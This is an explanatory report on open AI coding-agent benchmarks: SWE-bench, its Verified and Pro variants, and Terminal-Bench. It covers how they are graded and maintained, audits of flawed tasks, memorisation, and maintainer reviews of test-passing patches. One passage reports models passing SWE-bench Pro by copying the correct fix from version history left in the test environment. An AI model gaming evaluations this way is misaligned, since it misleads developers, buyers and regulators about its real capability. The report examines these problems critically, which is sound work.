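# Shared open benchmarks for AI agents: who maintains them, who audits them and what their scores can support

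## What an open agent benchmark is and who relies on its scores

A benchmark for AI agents is a set of tasks and the software that sets them up, lets an agent attempt them and checks which attempts succeeded. An agent here is a language model plus software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files and browsing the web. The main result is usually a pass rate, the share of tasks the agent solved. A benchmark is open to the extent that its makers publish it so that outsiders can run the same test.

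Developers quote benchmark pass rates when they release a model, companies look at them before choosing one, and governments have begun to build benchmarks into policy. Most people who rely on these scores will never run a test themselves, so they trust that the tasks make sense and that the grading software works. Whether that trust is reasonable depends on how a benchmark produces its scores and who maintains it.

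### One task, from bug report to verdict

Django is a widely used framework for building websites in the programming language Python. A user, Robert Grosse, reported in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that Django accepted usernames ending in a newline, an invisible line-break character. Django checked each name against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which was meant to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. But in Python, `$` also matches just before a newline at the end of the text, so these names passed the check. Grosse suggested replacing `^` with `\A` and `$` with `\Z`. During review, the developers found that only the ending mattered, and the pattern in Django's source code now reads `^[\w.@+-]+\Z`.

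This small repair later became a task in SWE-bench, a coding benchmark that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from the public history of 12 popular Python projects. They collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change, and discarded candidates if no test went from failing to passing or if the software would not install and run. That left 2,294 tasks. The process needs very little human effort, which its designers present as an advantage because it can keep supplying new tasks. But the process also didn't require anyone to judge whether a bug report contained enough information for a fair test.

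The username bug is labelled django__django-11099 in the copy of the data on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models. The task instruction is the text of Grosse's report. The environment is a snapshot of Django's code from just before the repair, on a machine with everything Django needs to run. The reference solution, which coding benchmarks call the gold patch, is the repair that Django's developers made, in two places in a single file. The grader is two lists of tests. Tests on the "fail-to-pass" list fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Tests on the "pass-to-pass" list already pass and should still pass after the repair, which checks that it hasn't broken anything else.

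An agent receives the report and the snapshot and outputs a patch, a file describing its proposed edits. The evaluation harness is the software that then runs the evaluation. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* lists five steps: prepare a container (a sealed software environment that behaves the same on different computers), apply the patch, run the tests, decide whether the patch resolves the issue, and write a report of the result. Users can also run the gold patch, the known correct answer, through the same steps to confirm that it passes on their machine.

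*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains that every test on both lists must pass, so a patch that fixes most of a bug counts the same as no patch. The documentation of mcpbr, a third-party tool for running such tests, uses the username task as its sample of a success, with all three fail-to-pass tests passing. Tasks in the full benchmark have a median of 51 further tests for existing behaviour. The last part of the benchmark is the leaderboard, a public table that ranks submitted systems by pass rate.

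Grading by tests lets the agent solve the problem in its own way. A patch that used Grosse's `\A` would pass as readily as the official one, because the two patterns accept and reject the same names in Django's configuration. But the tests cover only what Django's developers, who wrote them with one particular repair in mind, thought to check. Grosse's report also spells out a pattern that works, so an agent that passes has shown little more than that it can find two lines in a large codebase and change them. This success counts as much toward the pass rate as one on a task whose repair runs to hundreds of lines.

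### Why the environment enters the score

Grading a question-and-answer benchmark such as MMLU, by contrast, means checking the model's answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions against an answer key. The wording of the prompt can affect which letter the model picks, but little else can go wrong after that.

An agent's score depends on whether the container starts, the right versions of other software are present, the patch applies, and the tests finish before a time limit. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* describes separate counts for likely infrastructure failures, such as a web browser that never started, and for ambiguous failures, where either the environment or the patch could be to blame. Neither count removes a task from the total, so a browser that never started lowers the pass rate just as bad code would. Readers of the leaderboard can't tell the two apart without checking the logs.

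The set-up also shapes what the agent does before grading starts. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks independently, lists a cap on its *SWE-bench Verified* page of 2 million tokens (word fragments) that a model may read and write during a task, with a separate allowance for text the system has already stored. A model that exceeds the cap must submit whatever it has. With a looser cap, some of those unfinished attempts might have passed. Results also depend on the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its context and decides when it stops. A pass rate therefore measures a model, a scaffold, a machine and a set of limits together, and the same model can score differently when any of the others changes.

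### What "open" can cover

A benchmark can be partly open. Its makers can publish or withhold any of the tasks, the grader, the harness, and the transcripts, which are records of everything an agent wrote and did. They also decide whether anyone may submit results.

For most of its datasets, SWE-bench publishes everything, including the gold patches and tests, with a note asking people not to look at the patch if they are trying to solve the problem. The exception is the test portion of SWE-bench Multimodal, a version whose issues include screenshots and other images. In that portion, the patch and test fields are empty. According to SWE-bench's *Submit to Multimodal Leaderboard*, entrants send their patches to a grading service that the team runs, and the team limits the number of submissions to prevent abuse.

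When a benchmark's answers are public, anyone can check whether a task is sound, but the answers can also end up in the next model's training data, a problem known as contamination. Withholding the answers reduces that risk, but outsiders then have to trust the benchmark team's grading.

The leaderboards are less open than the code. According to SourcePulse's *experiments by SWE-bench*, a summary of the project's submissions repository, two of the leaderboards have since 18 November 2025 accepted entries only from academic teams and research institutions with open-source methods and peer-reviewed publications. Entrants must also supply their agents' reasoning traces and logs. A company with a proprietary agent can therefore download the tasks, run them and announce a result, but it can't enter that result on those two leaderboards. The SWE-bench team marks the runs on the leaderboard page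 that it performed or checked directly. For the other runs, readers rely to some degree on the people who submitted them.

Publishing a benchmark's materials does not guarantee that other people can reproduce its results. *BetterBench*, a 2024 assessment of 24 AI benchmarks by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, found that 17 had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the results in the original paper. Four had scripts for only some of the results, and three had scripts for all of them.

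### How a shared test serves accountability

If a developer announces that its new agent solves 70% of a set of tasks, outsiders can rerun the test to check the claim only if the tasks are public. Epoch AI does this for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human reviewers judged solvable. It uses 484 of them because of technical problems with the others, and it could show that the omission hardly matters. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, which scored 59.9% on the official leaderboard, would have scored 59.8% on the smaller set. Calculating this requires knowing which individual tasks the model solved, so a press release that gave only a percentage would not have been enough.

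A shared test also lets people compare systems on the same terms, provided somebody keeps those terms fixed. The general SWE-bench leaderboards mix all kinds of systems, so an entry may lead because of a clever scaffold rather than a better model. SWE-bench therefore added a "Bash Only" view, in which every model uses the same minimal scaffold with only a command line. SWE-bench numbers the versions of this setup so readers can see when two scores come from slightly different configurations.

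Finally, outsiders can dispute a claim in detail by showing that a particular task's tests reject a correct solution, or that its report gives the answer away. OpenAI later did this on a large scale, in audits that ended with the company withdrawing benchmarks it had recommended.

Rerunning an open benchmark takes resources. SWE-bench's harness needs at least 120 gigabytes of free disk space, which is manageable, but time can be the harder constraint. Epoch AI reports that All Hands, a team that builds coding agents, at first needed several days to run 300 tasks, and cut this to several hours by using 32 machines in parallel. The right to repeat a test is most useful to organisations with the resources to do so, and the public depends on a few of them being willing to run it.

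### Who relies on the scores

Reuel and colleagues interviewed more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers and worked out what each group wants from a benchmark. Model developers use scores to decide what to improve next and to persuade others to adopt their models. Businesses that build on those models use scores to choose one that suits their purpose. Researchers use them to decide which methods and weaknesses deserve more work. Regulators and standards bodies want to know whether a model complies with a rule. People who write benchmarks also need to see where existing tests fall short.

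The ARC Prize Foundation's *Benchmarks Matter*, a submission to the US government, lists investment, government procurement and trade policy among the things that evaluations shape, and recommends a federal office to track and interpret benchmarks. The foundation produces its own benchmark, so it has an interest in benchmarks being treated as important, but at least investors do hear the scores, because technology executives quote them in presentations to shareholders.

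A wrong score harms some of these people more than others. The computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo points out in *Compass and certificate* that a research team misled by a benchmark wastes only its own training cycle. When somebody approves a system that was not ready, the mistake harms users who had no part in the measurement. A product team that distrusts a benchmark can run a pilot before committing, but a regulator often cannot. The regulator therefore needs published evidence that others can compare and contest, and that remains reliable when companies start optimising for it.

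### Do scores predict anything outside the benchmark?

Outsiders may be able to repeat a test perfectly and still learn little about how the agent will behave at work. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) raise this serious objection in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, their summary of a workshop of over 40 experts held at the Brookings Institution in October 2025. Agents behave differently from one run to the next, which a single accuracy figure hides. They deal with users and organisations that no contained test reproduces. Developers also tune their systems to whatever the test rewards. If scores do not reliably predict behaviour in deployment, anyone who wants to certify an agent lacks the evidence to do it. Tabassi and colleagues therefore ask for pilots, monitored trials with real users and continued monitoring after release.

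In *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Reuel (2025) similarly criticizes what people infer from scores. Claims of "graduate-level reasoning" on the GPQA benchmark rest on 448 multiple-choice questions in three subjects, and Reuel does not think those questions test reasoning.

Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on the subject, concedes most of this but draws a different conclusion. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) sums up his view of benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable." In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt agrees with the standard criticisms and asks why benchmarks drove so much progress anyway. His answer is that rankings carry over from one dataset to another even though absolute scores do not. Researchers built an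 image collection as unlike the ImageNet benchmark as possible, apart from its size, trained the leading ImageNet-era systems on it from scratch, and found that the systems ranked in the same order. Koyejo cites a similar result from 2019, in which accuracy on new ImageNet test images fell by 11 to 14 percentage points but the order of the systems barely changed.

It is unclear how much this should reassure us about agent benchmarks. The experiments tested image classifiers, which have no scaffold and no container that might fail to start. Hardt also thinks the earlier stability has weakened for language models. Their training data includes unknown amounts of material resembling the test, so a worse model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them, but outsiders often can't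 do this with a closed commercial model. When a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding a few weak models can also change the order at the top.

Koyejo responds by asking which decision a score is supposed to support. A benchmark can help researchers decide what to work on and still be a poor basis for a regulator to certify an agent. The workshop's objection is strong against certification, because even an accurate pass rate does not show that an agent is fit for a hospital or a bank. The objection is much weaker against a narrower use that accountability needs first, which is checking developers' claims. If a developer claims a certain pass rate, outsiders can find out whether the claim is true and whether the tasks were sound, regardless of how well the rate predicts performance outside the benchmark.

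### Maintaining, auditing and governing

Keeping a benchmark worth relying on involves three jobs, and it helps to keep them apart because different people may do them.

Maintaining a benchmark means fixing, versioning and publishing its tasks and software. SWE-bench's team moved its harness into containers in June 2024, and Epoch AI credits the team with fixing many faulty tasks over the years. Much of the work is more routine, such as keeping the documentation consistent. SWE-bench's dataset guide currently lists 534 tasks in the "Lite" subset, while its leaderboard page lists 300.

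Auditing means systematically checking the tasks, grader, harness or published results for errors. Outsiders can do this if enough of the benchmark is open, but auditors who find a fault usually cannot correct the official version themselves.

Governing a benchmark means deciding what counts as a valid result, who may submit one and when to retire the benchmark. The November 2025 rule about academic teams was a governing decision that changed what readers can learn from the leaderboard without changing any task or test. One team maintains SWE-bench, governs it and checks some of the entries. The team also thanks OpenAI and Anthropic for financial or other support, and both companies' models appear in the benchmark's results. This is not evidence of favouritism, but it is a good reason to want some outside auditors.

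BetterBench was an early attempt to set standards for benchmarks. It divided a benchmark's life into design, implementation, documentation, maintenance and retirement, and scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria. Each criterion earned between 0 points if ignored and 15 if fully met, and an average of 10 counted as reasonably good. Design averaged 10.7, documentation 10.1, maintenance 9.7 and implementation 6.1. Only a few of the 24 benchmarks involved anything like a modern agent, and SWE-bench was not among them, so the scores describe the field in 2024, before most of the agent benchmarks now in use had needed years of upkeep.

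The maintenance score also looks too high. It was based on whether the developers had checked within the past year that the code still worked, whether users had a channel for feedback, and whether the project named a contact person. A benchmark could therefore earn full marks even if dozens of its tasks were wrong. Reuel and colleagues recommended that developers mark corrections with version numbers, but did not score this because they counted it among the considerations that depend on context or are hard to verify. They did not score retirement either, because most of the benchmarks they looked at were still in active use.

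## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro: recommended, audited and withdrawn

OpenAI has backed two public coding benchmarks and later told people to stop relying on each. In August 2024 it published SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of 500 tasks from SWE-bench, which academic researchers had released the year before. Developers were soon routinely reporting Verified scores when they released new models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting those scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026.

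These scores also mattered for safety assessments. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), a model's ability to complete software tasks without help was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy in the company's Preparedness Framework, the policy that guides its safety decisions. A test that marks correct work as wrong can make a model look less capable, and therefore less risky, than it is.

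OpenAI had built Verified to remove faults of this kind. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, looking for vague descriptions, tests that reject valid fixes and environments that break for unrelated reasons. According to Epoch AI, 93 developers took part. Eighteen months later, OpenAI checked for faults the reviewers had missed.

### The audit of Verified

In the six months before February 2026, the best published score on Verified rose slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they raised.

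The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests accept only one way of writing the solution. One such task, pylint-dev__pylint-4551, requires changing a diagram-drawing tool so that it shows a program's type hints. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. The task description doesn't mention it, so if a working solution uses a different name, the import fails and no tests run.

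Another 18.8% have tests for behaviour that the description leaves out. For example, the task sympy__sympy-18199 comes from a pull request that fixed three bugs in a mathematics library. The description covers only one of them but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the bug described and still failed. The remaining 5.1% have various other problems.

The reviewers found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Calling the benchmark "59% flawed" is misleading because OpenAI chose those 138 tasks from the ones o3 had trouble solving. Models tend to fail tasks whose tests reject correct solutions, so flawed tasks should be more common in that group than in the whole benchmark.

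The abstract of *SWE-Bench ProMax*, a later benchmark of code refactoring, misreports the figure as nearly 60% of "unsolved" Verified tasks. Models had solved many of the audited tasks. The leading model's score of 80.9% means it solved about 404 tasks, and only 362 tasks are outside the audited group, so it must have solved at least 42 of the 138 audited tasks.

The true share of flawed tasks in Verified could also be higher than 16%, because the auditors did not examine the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. The opposite flaw, tests so loose that wrong patches pass, would appear among those tasks. Even 16% is well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of Verified tasks contain errors. Epoch AI still publishes Verified results but now displays the label "Flawed" next to the benchmark's name.

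The 82 flawed tasks distort scores more as models improve. When agents failed most of the benchmark, flawed tasks were a small share of their failures. An agent that scores 80.9% leaves about 96 tasks unsolved, and most of those could be flawed. If a new model then gains two points, it might be better at programming, or it might have guessed a few more function names correctly.

### Testing whether models had memorised the answers

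OpenAI's other complaint was contamination. The company first noticed it in GPT-5.2's reasoning on a Django task, django__django-14725. The tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly specify. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. These tasks make up 6% of the benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in six months.

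To look for contamination more broadly, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For every Verified task, GPT-5 received the task's label, description, gold patch and tests. It then had 15 turns to elicit details of the task from the model being tested, adjusting its approach based on what worked. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had come out, on a scale from "none" to "strong". Because GPT-5's prompts could have revealed the answers, another judge checked the strong cases for leaks. OpenAI's staff then read the examples that the company published.

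All three models could reproduce either a gold patch or exact details of a description for at least some tasks. In one published example, Gemini 3 Flash was given only the label django__django-11099 and produced the correct patch for the Django username bug, with the right file, both changed lines and their line numbers. Its version of the bug report was less exact, giving the pattern that Django's developers eventually adopted instead of the slightly different one in Grosse's report. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code of the astronomy library Astropy word for word.

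These examples show contamination in models from three companies, but they don't show how many of the 500 tasks each model has memorized or where it learned the answers. Django's code and release notes are public, so a model can learn a fix from them without ever seeing SWE-bench. Filtering the benchmark's files out of the training data would not prevent this. The source hardly matters to someone choosing a model, because in both cases part of the score comes from familiarity with a few famous projects, which doesn't help with a company's private code.

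Contamination also makes the problem of overly strict tests worse. A model that has memorized the name `get_annotation` passes the pylint task, while a model that programs better but hasn't seen the name probably fails it. OpenAI concluded that gains on Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It stopped reporting the score and asked other developers to do the same.

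### The replacement

Scale had designed its benchmark with these problems in mind. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes 1,865 tasks from 41 code repositories, divided into three sets. The public set of 731 tasks comes from projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. Scale expected this to discourage companies from training on the projects' code. A private set of 276 tasks comes from the unpublished code of 18 startups, and Scale holds back the other 858 tasks for later checks.

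Scale took the tasks from real code changes, as SWE-bench's designers did, but put more human work into each one. Engineers built the environments by hand, and other experts rewrote the original notes as a problem statement and a list of requirements, adding the names of functions and classes where needed. Done well, this rewriting would have prevented the pylint failure. The tasks are also larger, with reference solutions averaging 107 lines across about four files. When Scale launched the benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5 led the public set with 23.3%.

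Before recommending Pro, OpenAI ran its contamination test on it and found fewer and milder cases than on Verified. No model reproduced a complete gold patch. OpenAI called Pro "not perfect" but recommended it on this evidence, before reviewing the quality of the tasks. There were already hints that the tasks needed review. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* reports, in a list of updates on the code-hosting site GitHub, that the company had removed some tests two weeks earlier, including ones that required the year to be 2025.

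In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit research group, announced that its public dashboard of AI progress would track the new benchmark because developers were shifting to it.

### The audit of Pro

The best score on Pro's public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then reviewed Pro as it had earlier reviewed Verified, but with far more help from AI. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the stages of the review.

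An automated filter first compared the instructions for all 731 public tasks with the tests and with models' attempted solutions. It flagged 286 tasks, or 39%, as possibly broken.

OpenAI then reviewed those 286 tasks in two ways. In the first, agents built on Codex, its coding product, investigated each task in its real environment, where they could run the tests, search the surrounding code and study how models had failed. Access to the code matters because a task description that looks vague may be clear to anyone who reads the neighbouring files. After several independent investigations of each task, a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set.

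In the second review, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task. They had to form their own view from the description, tests and gold patch before consulting the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks, or 34.1%, to be broken. OpenAI's headline figure of about 30% lies between the results of the two reviews.

OpenAI sorted the flaws into four types. Overly strict tests require implementation details that the instructions don't mention, as in the pylint task. Underspecified prompts omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that a programmer could not reasonably infer. Misleading prompts suggest the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass.

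An outside user later reported a clear case of a misleading prompt, described in *SWE-bench Pro* by the coding-tools company Morph. In a task from Navidrome, a music server, the written requirements specify that a function must return an empty value, but the official test requires a value whose ID is "1". An agent that follows the requirements therefore fails, while the gold patch passes because it doesn't follow them.

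The engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases. OpenAI adds that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task, which is hard to reconcile with the 37 flagged tasks missing from the engineers' own count of broken ones. The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

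Neither review included the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. OpenAI does not describe having engineers check a random sample of them to estimate how many broken tasks the filter missed, so the real share of broken tasks could be well above 34%. The filter also relied partly on records of failed attempts. These are good evidence of tests that are too strict, but a test that is too loose leaves no failure to investigate. Loose tests are therefore the flaw most likely to be undercounted, especially since people and agents already disagreed most about them.

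Datacurve, which has a competing benchmark, had looked for both kinds of grading error two months before OpenAI did. Morph reports that Datacurve found Pro's graders accepting wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejecting correct ones 24% of the time. Morph adds these figures together and says that about a third of trials were misgraded, but adding them is valid only if both are percentages of all trials. If the first is a percentage of wrong solutions and the second a percentage of correct ones, the overall error rate must be between 8.5% and 24%.

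### How models scored above the apparent ceiling

If 30% of the tasks are broken, an 80.3% score needs explaining. About 30 of the 200 broken tasks, or 4.1% of the benchmark by the agents' review, have low-coverage tests, which make a task easier. The other 170, or 23% of the benchmark, have flaws that should block a correct solution. A model that solved every task except those 170 would score 76.7%. To reach 80.3%, it must also have solved at least 26 of the tasks that supposedly reject correct work.

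Some of the flawed tasks in Verified can also be passed. If all 82 were impossible, no model could score above 83.6% on the 500-task benchmark, but Morph lists a score of 95.0% reported by Anthropic for Claude Fable 5. At that score, the model failed only 25 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the flawed ones.

The mildest explanation is that "broken" tasks are often unfair but only sometimes impossible. OpenAI described the flawed Verified tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible". A strong model may guess the exact function name the tests require from the project's naming conventions. The reviewers may also have wrongly labeled some tasks as broken, which is plausible given the gap between 200 and 249.

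Memorisation may also explain some of the scores, as developers now partly acknowledge. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) collects caveats that developers published alongside their scores. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it noted with the Pro score that "labs have noted evidence of memorization." In a footnote to its release of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported that its memorisation checks had flagged some of the problems in Verified, Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench.

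Scale's private set provides a partial check for memorisation, because no model should have seen that code. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on the public tasks and 23.4% on the private ones, while GPT-5 drops from 41.8% to 14.9%. Memorisation would produce such a gap, but so would harder code, and nobody outside Scale can inspect the private tasks to tell which.

Some models also passed by copying the correct fix from the project's version history, which was available inside the test environment. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro for this reason.

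Which explanation is right matters because inferring a project's conventions is a useful skill, while reciting or copying the fix shows almost nothing. OpenAI has not published the list of broken tasks. With that list and the patches that passed, anyone could start to tell the cases apart, for instance by looking for names that no programmer could have guessed.

Newer models also explain only part of the rise from 23.3% to 80.3%. A developer got the 80.3% using its own set-up. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, where Scale runs the models itself, the best score is 61.5%, well below the apparent ceiling. GPT-5, which scored 23.3% when the benchmark launched, now scores 41.8% on that leaderboard in a high-effort setting.

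### Patches that pass and patches that maintainers would accept

OpenAI's audits mostly concerned correct patches that the tests reject. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead studied whether the software projects' maintainers would accept patches that SWE-bench had marked as correct.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models, of which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the oldest and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the newest. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch.

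Maintainers can be inconsistent or picky, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so if maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the model's adjusted score is 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their patches than when automated tests did. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. It appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

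Maintainers rejected some patches over style or the project's coding standards, which SWE-bench was not designed to measure. They rejected others that passed every test but didn't properly fix the bug or broke something else, and those are grading errors by SWE-bench's own standard.

METR also converted the results into a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant acceptance by the maintainers. METR is confident that the gap is large, but not about its exact size, because Verified's tasks span too narrow a range of lengths. It found only weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores.

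The study shows that a 60% score does not mean an agent can handle 60% of a project's bug reports. It does not show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would normally revise the patch after a review. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks. The models are more than a year old, and METR points out that newer ones might do better.

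OpenAI's audit found more unfair tests than a side result from METR would suggest, but both findings could be right. OpenAI found that over half of the tasks o3 struggled with had tests that could reject correct solutions. In METR's study, maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected patch in only one task. METR's sample was small, not random and confined to three projects. An unfair test also lowers a model's score only when it rejects a correct patch, and many failed patches are simply wrong. The share of flawed tasks will therefore usually be larger than the share of points lost to them, so adding 16 points to a score is not a valid correction.

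### OpenAI as auditor

OpenAI sells coding agents that these benchmarks rank, so it has a stake in which benchmarks people trust. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro on July 8, the same week it released its model GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Pro by 64.6% to 80.0%, according to the table of developers' own scores that Morph reproduces.

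OpenAI also had a complicated relationship with Scale, the benchmark's owner. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reports that Meta, an OpenAI competitor, took a 49% stake in Scale for $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive. OpenAI had bought data from Scale and was already winding that work down. Scale has an interest in the results too, since a model from Meta, its part-owner, now leads both of its Pro leaderboards.

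The findings may still be right. An unfair test is unfair to every company's models, and OpenAI had to disown a benchmark it had helped create and then one it had recommended five months earlier. Readers can easily confirm the pylint and sympy examples because the tasks are public, but they cannot confirm the totals. Ganhotra objects that OpenAI published its findings without labels for individual tasks, and argues that leaderboards should come with an audit trail.

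With those labels, other researchers could recalculate every model's score without the broken tasks, see whether the ranking changes, and test whether the flaws hurt one company's models more than another's. Scale could check the disputed tasks directly and respond where it thought OpenAI was mistaken. The case for withholding the labels is weak, because the tasks and the gold patches are already public.

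Still, few others could have carried out this audit. Running a model 64 times on hundreds of tasks is expensive, as is paying five or six engineers to review each doubtful one. The first sign of contamination came from GPT-5.2's private reasoning, which OpenAI could read and outsiders generally cannot. If developers published audits only when they were willing to publish everything, people would probably still be quoting Verified scores with little idea of what was wrong with them. A company in this position should publish its labels along with its audit, but publishing only part is much better than publishing nothing.

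### Repairs and replacements

Developers also encountered the faulty environments that SWE-bench's maintainers have been repairing. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran GPT-5 on only 477 of the 500 Verified tasks and Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, because the rest did not work reliably on their systems. Anthropic later got all 500 running, but a task that runs can still have unfair tests. The SWE-bench website still presents the subset as suitable "for reliable evaluation".

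Morph, citing Scale's documentation, reports that Scale released a repaired version, SWE-Bench Pro V2, on September 22, 2026, about eleven weeks after OpenAI's retraction. It has 642 validated public tasks instead of 731. Agents now work offline, and grading takes place in a fresh environment. Scale has kept the old set available so people can reproduce earlier results.

It is unclear how far V2 fixes the problems the audit found. It has 89 fewer tasks than the original, while OpenAI's two reviews found 200 and 249 broken tasks. If V2 is drawn from the original 731, it still contains at least 111 tasks that OpenAI considered broken, though Scale may have rewritten them or may disagree with OpenAI about them. Scale reports that the gold patches solve all 642 tasks, but the complaint was that other correct solutions fail. The pylint task has this flaw even though its gold patch passes. Checking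 for it requires writing other correct solutions and running them.

Because of V2, readers also need to check which tasks produced any later Pro score. The default Hugging Face download now contains the 642 tasks, but Scale Labs' page still describes 731 and mentions neither V2 nor the audit. Claude Opus 5.5 appeared on the day of V2's release, and its reported score of 89.9% could in principle refer to either set.

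Some of Pro's problems were in its harness, which OpenAI's review of the tasks did not cover. In July 2026 an outside contributor reported to Scale that, in one way of running the benchmark, the harness stopped waiting for test results after 60 seconds. Many of the Go and JavaScript projects have tests that take longer. Morph explains that the harness recorded those tasks as unsolved without an error message, so a correct patch could fail because the tests were slow.

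OpenAI proposes replacing old pull requests, which developers wrote for colleagues who could ask questions, with new tasks written by experienced programmers specifically for testing models. These tasks will be hard to write well. To make a task fair, its writer has to spell out what the hidden tests require, and the result may no longer resemble anything a programmer would be asked to do. Snorkel AI, another data company, makes this criticism of Pro in *Senior SWE-Bench*, showing a task description of about 6,000 characters that names some 39 pieces of code. Snorkel's own benchmark gives agents shorter, more natural requests and uses a second agent to write tests that fit whatever solution comes back, so it depends on that second agent being right.

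Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark comes closer to METR's standard. For its first version, open-source maintainers wrote criteria for whether they would merge a change. In *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a solution that misses an essential criterion gets zero, and other solutions get a weighted score. In October 2026 the best result Cognition listed was 45.5%, for Claude Opus 5.5. This benchmark, too, comes from a company that sells a product in the market it measures, the coding agent Devin.

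## Terminal-Bench: maintaining a benchmark through versioned releases

Developers often quote Terminal-Bench scores when they release a model. The team behind the benchmark repairs faulty tasks and publishes the repairs as numbered versions, whereas OpenAI has twice abandoned a faulty benchmark. The team has released six versions since May 2025. The repairs make the scores more accurate, but readers can't directly compare scores from different versions.

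### What it tests and who runs it

Terminal-Bench tests agents on work done in a terminal, the window where a programmer types commands. Unlike SWE-bench, it isn't limited to changing existing code. Tasks have included configuring a web server, cracking the password of an archive file and installing Windows 3.11. Merrill, Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal-Bench*, describe the 89 tasks of version 2.0, each with its own environment, a solution written by a person, and tests that check the agent's work. Answers to later tasks include chip designs, mathematical proofs and sheet music. A typical task in version 3.0 has 20 files and 4,000 lines of code.

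Snorkel AI's *Evaluating coding agent capabilities with Terminal-Bench* (2025) names Stanford University and the Laude Institute, a nonprofit that funds computing research, as the project's leaders. Ryan Marten heads the current work, and more than 100 people wrote or reviewed tasks for version 3.0. The team also builds Harbor, the evaluation harness it introduced with version 2.0.

The first five rows of this table follow the history in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*.

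| Version | Released | Tasks | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder tasks and the Harbor harness |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | Repairs to 28 tasks |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New set of tasks |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | Eight tasks removed, about 20 repaired, new time limits |
| 4.1 | November 2026 | 66 | Repairs to graders |

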